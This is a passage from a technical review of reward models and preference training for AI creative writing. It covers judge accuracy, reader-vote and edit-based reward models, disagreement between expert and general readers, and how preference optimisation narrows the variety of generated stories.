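and best-of-N with N = 16 picks a text that is on average about 1.77·ρ standard deviations better than the system's usual output:

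| Accuracy on random pairs | Correlation between score and quality | Average gain in quality from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 52.7% | 0.08 | 0.15 standard deviations |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 68% | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| 78% | 0.77 | 1.36 |

These estimated gains are optimistic for the models above. The benchmark's pairs were chosen for a clear difference in quality, so accuracy on random pairs is probably lower. The formula also leaves out the rare texts that a reward model badly overrates, which turn up with heavier training.

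Newer AI judges have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 526 texts from WritingPreferenceBench. With a simple prompt, accuracy ranged from 51.1% for GPT-4o-mini to 63.9% for Qwen3-32B, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%. Neither this study nor the original one covers the leading models of late 2026.

Chen, Dong and colleagues showed the judges each pair of texts in both orders. Kimi-K2.6's verdict changed with the order on 11% of pairs, GPT-5.2's on 46% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on 62%. A judge whose verdict changes is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those pairs is exactly 50%. When those pairs are removed from the published figures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is right on about 72% of its remaining pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on about 57%, so the more consistent of the two was not the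 more accurate. A developer could use DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict when both orders agree and treat the other pairs as ties.

### Upvotes as a measure of quality

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turned these votes into preference pairs.

Earlier stories have more time to collect upvotes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair of stories only if the later one had more. They also required at least 10 upvotes for each story and a clear gap between the two vote counts. The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

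The filters mattered more than the quantity of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but without the length correction, levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred the longer story. But the test pairs passed the same filters as the final training data, so part of the advantage of filtering comes from training on pairs that resemble the test.

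With the filtered data, the best standard reward model and the best generative one both reached 78%. The best AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and several others scored about 70%. Reddit readers' choices are therefore fairly predictable, even for models that never trained on them.

Fein and colleagues used Movva and colleagues' method for describing preference data to find out what voters preferred. Stories did better if they showed a character's inner thoughts, played with the conventions of storytelling or had witty, darkly funny dialogue. They did worse if they explained an invented world at length. The researchers also read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a joke. In one winning story of 50 words, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone, pours out the shampoo and washes her hair.

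That story is clever, and it suits readers who are scrolling through a dozen replies. A quieter story that improves on a second reading would probably get fewer votes. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also reflect humour, social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation. Their timing rule may strengthen the effect of reputation, since a story that wins despite being posted later may have a well-known author.

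Fein and colleagues then tested whether their standard reward model could judge new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generated 64 stories per prompt for 40 prompts, and the reward model scored them. Forty-six people in the US and UK compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. These readers preferred the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model generalises, but the result is weak, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. The readers may not have shared Reddit users' taste, or the reward model may have learned differences between human stories that matter little among AI-written ones.

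### Learning from professional edits

Reward models can instead learn from professional writers' edits. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professionals had edited to remove problems such as clichés, ornate prose and needless explanation. It treated each edited version as better than the original and also used quality scores from 1 to 10 for both. The two versions share most of their content, so they differ largely in what a skilled writer thought worth fixing. The texts in an ordinary preference pair can differ in many other ways, and both can be bad.

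Chakrabarty and colleagues trained several reward models on 1,000 of these paragraphs and tested them on a new benchmark made from five existing datasets. Fein and colleagues later ran their own reward model on the same datasets, which allows a direct comparison:

| Dataset | What it compares | Trained on Reddit votes | Trained on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style Mimic | Two human-written texts | 66.8% | 67.3% |
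| LM Arena | Two AI-written texts, judged by the public | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI-written texts | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| LAMP-test | AI drafts and professionally edited versions | 47.8% | 72.6% |
| Art or Artifice | Longer human and AI-written stories | 47.2% | 80.6% |

The Reddit-trained model was right on 78% of Reddit pairs but only 52% of all these pairs combined. It did clearly better than chance only on Style Mimic, the one dataset that, like its training data, contains only human writing. Training on one audience's approval of one kind of text was almost useless for judging how well a professional had repaired an AI draft.

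The edit-trained model also has limits. Part of its success comes from telling human writing from AI writing, which an AI detector can do without judging quality. Pangram, a commercial detector, scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror and 65% overall, slightly ahead of the best AI judge. On Style Mimic, where detecting AI writing doesn't help, the edit-trained model did no better than the Reddit-trained one or OpenAI's o1. It was near chance on Arena votes. In a test from *StoryAlign*, where a reward model has to pick the preferred story out of four, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

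The reward model trained on edits scored 72.6% on LAMP-test, which is the most useful of these results. GPT-4o scored 38%, so it disagreed with the professionals' edits more often than not. A developer who wants to help a system revise its own clumsy paragraphs could reasonably use the edit-trained model, but it would be a poor choice for predicting which story forum users will like.

### Whether written reasoning helps

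Ying and colleagues concluded that judging creative writing requires intermediate reasoning, while Fein and colleagues found that it made their reward models worse. Further evidence comes from Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, who trained reward models to compare continuations of a story and tested them on 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. The table puts these results beside two others:

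| Study | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, English averages | 52% | 67%, or 60% with the later result |
| Fein and colleagues | 78% | 72% |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | 54% | 68% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, 70-billion-parameter Llama | 58–61% | 67–69% |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-32B as AI judge | 62% | 64% |

Ying and colleagues' comparison is the weakest of these, because their two groups of reward models differ in base model and training data. Fein and colleagues compared generative reward models trained on the same story pairs, some to answer only "A" or "B" and others to write an explanation first. Their result is therefore better evidence about the effect of reasoning, but only for the kind they used.

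GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations used for training. As a judge, it agreed with Reddit's votes 70% of the time, so a reward model that learned to reason like GPT-4.1 may also have learned its preferences. Li, Lei and colleagues were more selective. They used explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro and, of more than 4,000 pairs, kept only the 1,400 or so for which its verdict matched the human label whichever text came first. They then rewarded the model for correct verdicts, regardless of its reasons, and its accuracy rose from 63% to 68%.

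The amount of data may matter as well. Fein and colleagues had 43,827 pairs, enough for a model to learn what Reddit users prefer from the verdicts alone. With only 1,000 edited paragraphs or a few thousand choices by screenwriters, explanations could supply knowledge about writing that a model can't learn from so few verdicts. But the most accurate model trained on edits scored 74.3% without any explanations, and it was much smaller than the Llama models.

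Explanations may also help a model more during training than when it judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues' best Llama model, which scored 70.2%, was given explanations during training but gave only a verdict when tested. Versions that wrote their own explanations scored slightly lower. Among AI judges without special training, Ying and colleagues found almost no link between reasoning ability and accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). The 2-point gain for Qwen3-32B could be chance. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning made no meaningful difference when AI judges rated the creativity of images.

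The annotators' tasks also differed. Ying and colleagues' annotators applied a written rubric, and the screenwriters gave reasons based on criteria such as coherence and consistent characters. A model that works through similar criteria has a good chance of reaching the same verdict. Reddit readers had no rubric, and someone who upvotes the shampoo story because it made them laugh doesn't first assess its structure. Fein and colleagues found that the judges' verdicts were more often correct when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

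Long texts might also make written reasoning less reliable. *RMGAP* (2026) reports that one generative reward model fell from 65.7% on reasoning tasks to 62.4% on writing tasks, whereas a standard one rose from 65.9% to 67.7%. The paper suggests that surface variation in longer texts interferes with generative models' judgements. To separate these possible causes, researchers would need to train the same base model on pairs from the same set, varying the number of pairs and the source of the explanations.

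### Whether people prefer the resulting writing

Liu and Wang (2026) also found, in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, that higher accuracy on preference pairs doesn't necessarily produce a better trained system. The more direct test is whether people prefer what the system writes.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their reward model as a way to choose between drafts. GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 first drafts, and versions of the same models trained on professional edits produced 20 revisions of each. Nine professional writers then ranked three texts: the first draft, the highest-scoring revision, and a random revision that outscored the draft. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing well among the revisions rather than from editing alone.

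A writer agreed with the reward model 55% of the time when its scores for two texts were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than 3 points apart. The 80% is higher than Fein and colleagues' 56.4%, although the judges and texts were different. Chakrabarty and colleagues still describe the edited writing as nowhere near expert quality.

*StoryAlign* also reports success with best-of-N. Its developers trained a reward model on about 100,000 story pairs. People ranked 16 AI-written stories for each of about 100 premises, and the reward model's choice beat those of five other reward models in 68–75% of cases and lost in 14–26%. These results don't show how much better its choices were than random picks. More than half of the reward model's training labels came from a language model, so it learned partly from AI preferences.

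None of these experiments trained a writing model against the reward, and choosing among 16 or 20 drafts is only mild optimization. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes systems that were trained this way, with rewards based on written criteria. Human experts gave its 8-billion-parameter model an average score of 0.741, compared with 0.684 for a competing writing model four times the size. However, the experts used the same criteria as the paper's AI evaluators, so their scores measure how well the writing met those criteria more than how much an ordinary reader would enjoy it.

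Li, Lei and colleagues provide the most direct test. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model to continue stories from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far. For each prompt, the model wrote several continuations, and the generative reward model compared them with one picked at random. A continuation earned +1 if it won and −1 if it lost. People then compared the trained system's stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts:

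| Trained system compared with | Preferred the trained system | Tie | Preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before this training | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A version trained with a standard reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The second comparison changed both the reward model and how training weighted each example. When the researchers kept the new weighting and changed only the reward model, people still preferred the system trained with the generative reward model 62.7% of the time. In this setting, training with a reward model that agreed with screenwriters on 68% of pairs led to better stories, by human judgment, than training with one that agreed on 54%.

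It is less clear whose taste the system learned. The main text describes more than 4,000 training pairs labelled by screenwriters, plus further pairs on which several AI models agreed. An appendix instead attributes the preference data to models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The win over Gemini comes from a narrow task that only the trained system had practised. The task was to follow a detailed outline, which leaves much of the invention to whoever wrote the outline, so these win rates can't show whether the system would come up with a better story on its own.

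## How expert and general readers differ over AI writing

Expert and general readers can disagree about whether AI writing is better than human writing. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that people with no special knowledge of poetry rated AI poems above poems by famous authors, including Shakespeare. They suggested that the AI poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human ones for incoherence. That year, literary critics judged film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron far better than GPT-4's. A reward model trained on one group's choices would learn to favour writing that the other group might rate lower.

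### Two kinds of reader

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain such conflicts by modelling each reader separately. They combined five datasets, totalling 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories the reader had scored higher, then recorded which features the model relied on.

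A clustering program sorted the readers into two groups without data on who was an expert. For the group of mostly lay readers, the most useful features were readability, sentence structure and varied vocabulary. For the group of mostly critics and professional writers, the most useful features were the range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. Literature students were spread across both groups.

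Marco and colleagues conclude that AI stories succeed when they have the features a particular audience values. But each dataset had only one kind of reader, and the experts also saw much stronger human writing, as four of the datasets show:

| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | How often readers favoured AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
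| Literature students | Writing students | Twelve language models | 23% |
| Critics | Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| Critics and writers | Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

Business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories. The two reader profiles have the same weakness, because a feature can help predict someone's choices only if the stories differ on it. If the AI stories in one dataset are all cheerful and the human ones aren't, it will look as if that dataset's readers care about emotional tone.

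### The same pairs, judged by both groups

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, avoided this problem by showing both kinds of reader the same texts. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 admired authors such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. For each excerpt of up to 450 words, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of their style and a summary of the excerpt's intended content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same instructions.

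The 28 writers then judged pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by AI, but never their own work. So did 516 general readers, college graduates from the US and UK recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The researchers didn't tell the judges which excerpt was AI-written. In separate comparisons, they asked which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the original author's style.

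The paper reports the results as odds ratios, which are above 1 when readers preferred AI text and below 1 when they preferred human text. General readers picked the AI excerpt as better written 57.4% of the time, so its odds of winning were 57.4 to 42.6, or 1.35. The human excerpt's odds were 42.6 to 57.4, or 0.74. Dividing 1.35 by 0.74 gives the odds ratio of 1.82.

This ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. The trained readers' ratio for quality was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. In fact they picked the human excerpt 73% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as the AI one. The table gives the share of choices that went to AI text, with the odds ratio in brackets. It includes a second test, in which GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on each author's books:

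| Question | AI text | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written | Prompting only | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Better written | Fine-tuned | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Closer to the author's style | Prompting only | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

With prompting alone, the two groups also differed in how they compared the AI models. General readers picked GPT-4o's excerpts over the human ones 62% of the time and Claude's 60%. Trained readers picked GPT-4o's only 19% of the time and Claude's 43%. A developer who asked only general readers would have seen little reason to choose Claude over GPT-4o.

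### What agreement means for a reward model

The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. For the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If chance agreement is 50%, two trained readers would agree on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on about 54%.

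These figures limit how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose a share q of readers prefers the more popular excerpt in a pair. Two randomly chosen readers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

and, with chance agreement at 50%, kappa is the average of (2q − 1)² across pairs. A kappa of 0.08 corresponds to a q of about 64%, and a kappa of 0.41 to about 82%. A reward model that gives each excerpt the same score for everyone therefore can't predict more than about 64% of general readers' choices, even if it knows the majority's favourite in every pair.

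Inattention probably explains only part of the general readers' low agreement, because Chakrabarty and colleagues required written reasons and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. But they didn't ask anyone the same question twice, so we can't tell from their data whether the readers had different tastes or weak preferences.

A reward model can still learn from such ratings. Across 2,850 judgments, individual differences largely cancel out and leave a small but reliable preference for AI text. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 57.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.30. If the base policy used the styles of the prompted AI excerpts and the human excerpts equally often, training with strong optimization pressure (β = 10, where a larger β means a stronger push towards high scores) would raise the AI style's share to 95%. Trained readers rejected that style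 73% of the time.

Adding a few experts to the pool wouldn't prevent this. For the quality question, 19 general readers and 3 trained readers judged each prompted pair. If all 22 votes counted equally, AI text would still win 53% of them. Trained readers would have to supply about a quarter of the ratings for the two kinds of text to tie. So when developers pool ratings, the mix of raters they recruit can determine which style the system learns.

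### Training on an author's books

For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They divided the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe each one, and trained each copy to reproduce its author's excerpts from the descriptions. They left out the passages that the writers and models had to imitate. This imitation training used no reward model or ratings.

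After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text. When judging quality, trained readers chose GPT-4o's text 19% of the time with prompting and 58% with fine-tuning. For general readers, the figure rose from 62% to 70%. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompted test covered 50 authors and the fine-tuned test only 30 of them, but it suggests that one system can please both audiences. Trained readers had objected to the models' usual prose, and fine-tuning removed much of what they disliked.

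Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report a larger convergence between expert and lay judges. Three experts and five lay judges compared each pair of texts, and the majority in each group decided the winner. When the AI text came from prompted models, human text won 82.7% of pairs among experts and 44.0% among lay judges, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. With fine-tuned models, the gap fell to 6.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

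The two papers almost certainly report the same experiment. Both describe 28 writers, 50 authors and 240 pairs, with the same ethics approval number and the same agreement figures for experts. The 2026 paper has 131 lay judges, as did the first version of the 2025 paper, according to The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors writing styles*. The later version of the 2025 paper has 516. The two papers therefore don't confirm each other, but the larger sample gives a better estimate of general readers' taste.

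With that sample, the gap between expert and general readers' individual choices about quality fell from 30 points to 12, and the remaining difference was statistically significant (p = 0.00006). The earlier analysis made the initial gap look larger because it counted a two-to-one vote among experts as a complete win for human text. It could also easily miss a smaller gap, since a difference of 6.7 points was only six of the 90 fine-tuned pairs.

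Why fine-tuning won over the trained readers is less clear. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers tended to reject prompted excerpts that Pangram rated as AI-like, while general readers didn't. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of this link. Some trained readers may have marked excerpts down because they recognised them as AI prose. If so, fine-tuning could have helped partly by disguising the source. But general readers' approval also rose, which suggests that the writing itself improved.

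### What readers say they like

If general readers' tastes differ, a developer could try asking each person what they enjoy. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people from English-speaking countries. Each answered questions about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they value in a text, then chose the passage they preferred from each of 100 pairs. The short passages came from old and modern fiction, poetry, Reddit stories and AI models. Three people judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (average kappa 0.14).

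Readers' stated tastes predicted these choices only weakly. A language model given only a person's survey answers and demographic details predicted 61% of their choices, and the best method that used survey answers reached about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The survey answers may have contributed little even to that 63%, because the method also learned from other readers' choices and the researchers didn't test it without the survey answers. Some answers did match behaviour. In one group of nine people with similar choices, all said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers, and the group tended to choose suspenseful passages.

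Chung and colleagues report that a model trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted the rest with 76% accuracy, compared with 68% for a model that predicted the majority's choice. This is their main evidence for personalisation, but the comparison is unfair. They tested each personal model after each of ten rounds of training, on the same ten or so choices, and kept the best result. A model that made new random guesses in every round would average about 74% if scored this way. Successive rounds usually give similar predictions, so the real inflation is smaller, but it could still account for the whole advantage. The majority model was tested on about 200 pairs, so chance affected its score much less. A simpler personal model, whose score was not picked from several rounds, reached 62%, about the same as the methods that used stated tastes.

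The readers did share one preference. When they compared AI text with human text, only six of the 60 chose the human text more often. However, the human passages were 150-word extracts from random points in longer works, while the AI models wrote theirs on a given topic. The AI passages may have been easier to follow simply because they were more self-contained.

### Whose judgment should count

Creativity researchers have long argued for using expert judges. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed that a work is creative to the extent that judges who know the field independently agree that it is. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's trained readers come close to this standard. Their agreement on quality reached a kappa of 0.67 on the fine-tuned excerpts, and they often gave the same reasons. Two of them, for example, separately objected that one excerpt imitating Annie Ernaux explained too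 much.

General readers praised writing for flowing well or being easy to follow more often than experts did. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. If the task is to imitate Wallace, this reader is faulting the writing for doing what was asked, and an expert's judgment is more useful. Experts can also explain what a writer should fix, which can't be learned from a vote alone.

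But agreement among experts may come from shared training as much as from insight. All 28 lived in the US and were between 25 and 35, and most had studied in similar programmes. They had also written the human excerpts, so they were judging their peers' work by shared standards. One of them compared the uniform voice of AI to the "homogenizing impulse" of such programmes. Another admitted looking mainly for readability and perhaps choosing easier writing over something more unusual. Amabile's method can't show whether such a group is right, because it measures creativity by the group's agreement.

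The argument for favoring general readers' preferences is that most writing is for them. Someone who needs a eulogy or a bedtime story has good reason to want prose that listeners can follow, even if an expert would prefer something more demanding. Chakrabarty and colleagues also argue that general readers are closer to the people who buy books. But the participants in their study were paid to compare excerpts of about a page, so their choices don't show which book they would finish, recommend or remember a year later.

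General readers don't always favour AI either. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that readers still preferred human translations of books. They agreed more often when one version of a passage was clearly better than when they had to choose between whole translations. Readers also highlighted good and bad wording, and in 92% of judgments without ties, they preferred the version with the better balance of the two. Developers might therefore learn more by asking general readers to mark the words they like and dislike than by asking only for an overall choice.

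Both groups' choices also leave out who wrote the text, which many readers care about. Weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of the writers which of their preferred excerpts were by AI. Several were upset, and one said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work". Their dismay shows that they cared about more than the prose, not that they had misjudged it. A blind test is a fair way to compare prose, but it can't measure how much readers care, on reflection, about who wrote it.

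Marco and colleagues reject a universal standard for good writing and want evaluations that take the reader into account. A developer could do this by keeping separate scores for expert and general readers, and preferring outputs that do well on both. The fine-tuned excerpts show that such outputs exist. Where the scores conflict, the developer can often tell from the request which should count for more, since a story for a literary magazine has a different audience from a verse for a birthday card. But many requests don't name an audience, and then the developer has to choose one. Following each user's past choices would avoid imposing someone else's taste, but readers who have always chosen easy prose would find it harder to discover that they like anything else.

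## Why preference training makes creative output more alike

A preference pair can record that a reader liked one story more than another, but not that the reader would be disappointed to get that story every day. Suppose thirty teachers each ask for a goldfish poem, and each prefers neat couplets to free verse. Each choice may be sound, and a system that gives all thirty nearly the same couplets satisfies each teacher. Someone collecting the poems for a school anthology would immediately notice how similar they are, but the training data doesn't include judgments from anyone in that position.

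The reward model has the same limitation because it scores one output at a time. A system's average reward weights each output's score by how often the system writes it, so the average is highest when the system always writes the single top-scoring poem. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards sameness to this averaging. The penalty for moving away from the base policy counteracts that pressure without removing its cause. Researchers call the resulting sameness diversity loss or mode collapse.

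### How a majority taste becomes near-certainty

Suppose 60% of readers prefer style A to style B, and the base policy writes each style half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Training multiplies the odds of A by the exponential of β times that gap, which gives

odds of A after training = (0.6/0.4)^β

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a general version of this formula. They report that developers usually choose a distance penalty equivalent to a β between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the trained system would write A:

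| Readers who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Under strong pressure, a model can learn to choose the same one of two synonyms almost every time, even if people barely distinguish between them. These figures are exact solutions of the training objective, and a real training run may not reach them.

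Amplifying the majority is useful when the minority is wrong. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question, a system that gives that answer 98% of the time improves on the raters. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and that much of this disagreement may be random noise. But the 40% who prefer free verse haven't made a mistake. Even if couplets have the higher average value, which pooled ratings don't guarantee, hardly any reader will see free verse, including those who prefer it.

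In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from the same mathematics that the standard objective itself specifies a collapsed system, so a better training algorithm would only bring the system closer to that collapse. They also show that equal scores don't restore variety. If the base policy writes couplets 90% of the time and free verse 10%, and both score the same, the split stays at 90/10 for any β.

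### A taste for familiar text

Ties may be rare anyway if raters lean towards whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. As a measure of typicality they use the probability that a base model gives a text. If raters reward typicality, the score becomes

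r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_base(y)

where r_true is the score the output deserves on its merits and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the trained system gives

π(y) = π_base(y)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β · r_true(y)) / Z

Suppose three poems are equally good and the base policy writes them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Unbiased scores would leave these probabilities unchanged. With α = 0.2 and β = 10, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most common poem becomes much more common, even though it is no better than the others.

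To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model's probabilities were used. In a second test on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52–62% of pairs.

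There is good evidence that predictability and helpfulness ratings are linked, but it is less clear that the link is a bias. A clearer answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, and matching answers on correctness doesn't rule that out. The result also may not carry over to fiction, where readers sometimes want surprise, because HelpSteer contains ordinary assistant answers.

The estimated α can't be put directly into the formula either, because the formula uses the probability of the whole text, whereas the test used an average per token. For texts of 200 tokens, 0.57 on the per-token scale corresponds to about 0.003 on the whole-text scale, so with β = 10 the exponent is only about 1.03. Training could still favour typical text strongly. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its competitor had 1.42 times the odds of winning, and β = 10 would turn that into a factor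 of 33. Together, these figures suggest a drift towards predictable prose more than endless repetition of one text.

### Which stage of training removes variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the point at which variety disappears. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers release its training data and its intermediate versions. Two variants, Think and Instruct, went through fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Think learned to reason at length from the outputs of two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader mix. The researchers drew 16 outputs for each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

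| Variant | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Preference training is therefore not the only cause. It had little effect on Think, perhaps because there was little variety left to lose. The choice of fine-tuning examples mattered more. Instruct was fine-tuned from the already narrowed Think model, and its broader data restored some of the variety. Versions that skipped both fine-tuning and DPO kept 93% of the variety.

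The study is better evidence about DPO as a technique than about human approval, because a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs. The type of task may matter too. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which DPO caused the steepest fall in variety for story writing.

The variety of Olmo's own stories fell by 63% in both variants. Sixteen stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while sixteen from the trained models were about as varied as 2.6. Think's stories became more alike in content even though their wording became much more varied. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

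Some of the lost variety was probably not worth keeping, since a base model's stories can differ because they contain different mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured this by counting only correct outputs. About 83% of the fall in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. This calculation isn't possible for stories because they have no correct answers.

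### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to find where one stock story comes from. They collected 20,000 stories from four small models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts such as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and the name Elias in 26%. At least one of eleven words, including these two, "Elara", "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88%.

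Human fiction doesn't explain why the name "Elias" is so common in the AI stories. It was about 900 times as frequent there as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and it was also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data. This counts against typicality as the whole explanation, because readers can't have favoured Elias as a familiar name from novels.

The later training data contained more of the pattern, but still not much. Of 78,958 stories used to train Olmo 3 after pretraining, 3,053 (about 4%) contained at least one of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the fine-tuning examples, 8.0% in the preferred answers used for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, leaving the lighthouse as a safe choice.

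They didn't retrain the model without those stories, so the tracing shows where the pattern occurs but doesn't establish what caused it. They also counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected answers, the pairs would not train the model to favour them. Because "baker" and "mayor" are among the eleven words, many of the 3,053 stories may have nothing to do with lighthouses.

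A small advantage in comparisons would be enough, though. Suppose a model writes about lighthouses in 1% of its stories before preference training. With β = 10, that share would rise to about 47% if lighthouse stories won 61% of comparisons with other stories. By the covariance rule, this could happen even if readers didn't care about lighthouses, as long as lighthouses tended to appear in stories that readers liked for other reasons.

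AI stories are alike in how they handle theme and plot, as well as in their names and settings. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research by Russell and colleagues, who found that AI stories over-explain their themes and favour tidy plots with a single thread.

### Models that are too varied

Sameness isn't built into language models, however. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared the similarity of a model's answers to one prompt with the similarity of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are more alike. On questions from three social surveys, three of the four small models tested had ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so in some cases the models' solutions were more varied than human programmers'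 solutions.

When the researchers fine-tuned the models on enough human answers, the ratios moved towards 1 from both directions. They also prove a limit on how far variety can be off. If "match rate" is the probability that two independent answers are the same, then

|match rate of model − match rate of people| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

A model that imitates a population closely enough must therefore be about as varied as that population. Preference training instead teaches a model to produce high-scoring answers, and more data only makes it do so more reliably. The study included no preference training and no creative writing, so it supports a possible remedy more than it counts against the mechanisms above.

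### Pictures with the same face

The same thing happens in image generation. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, studied FLUX, an open image model, after training against a reward model of human preferences. They tested it on prompts that explicitly asked for different people, art styles, layouts and lighting:

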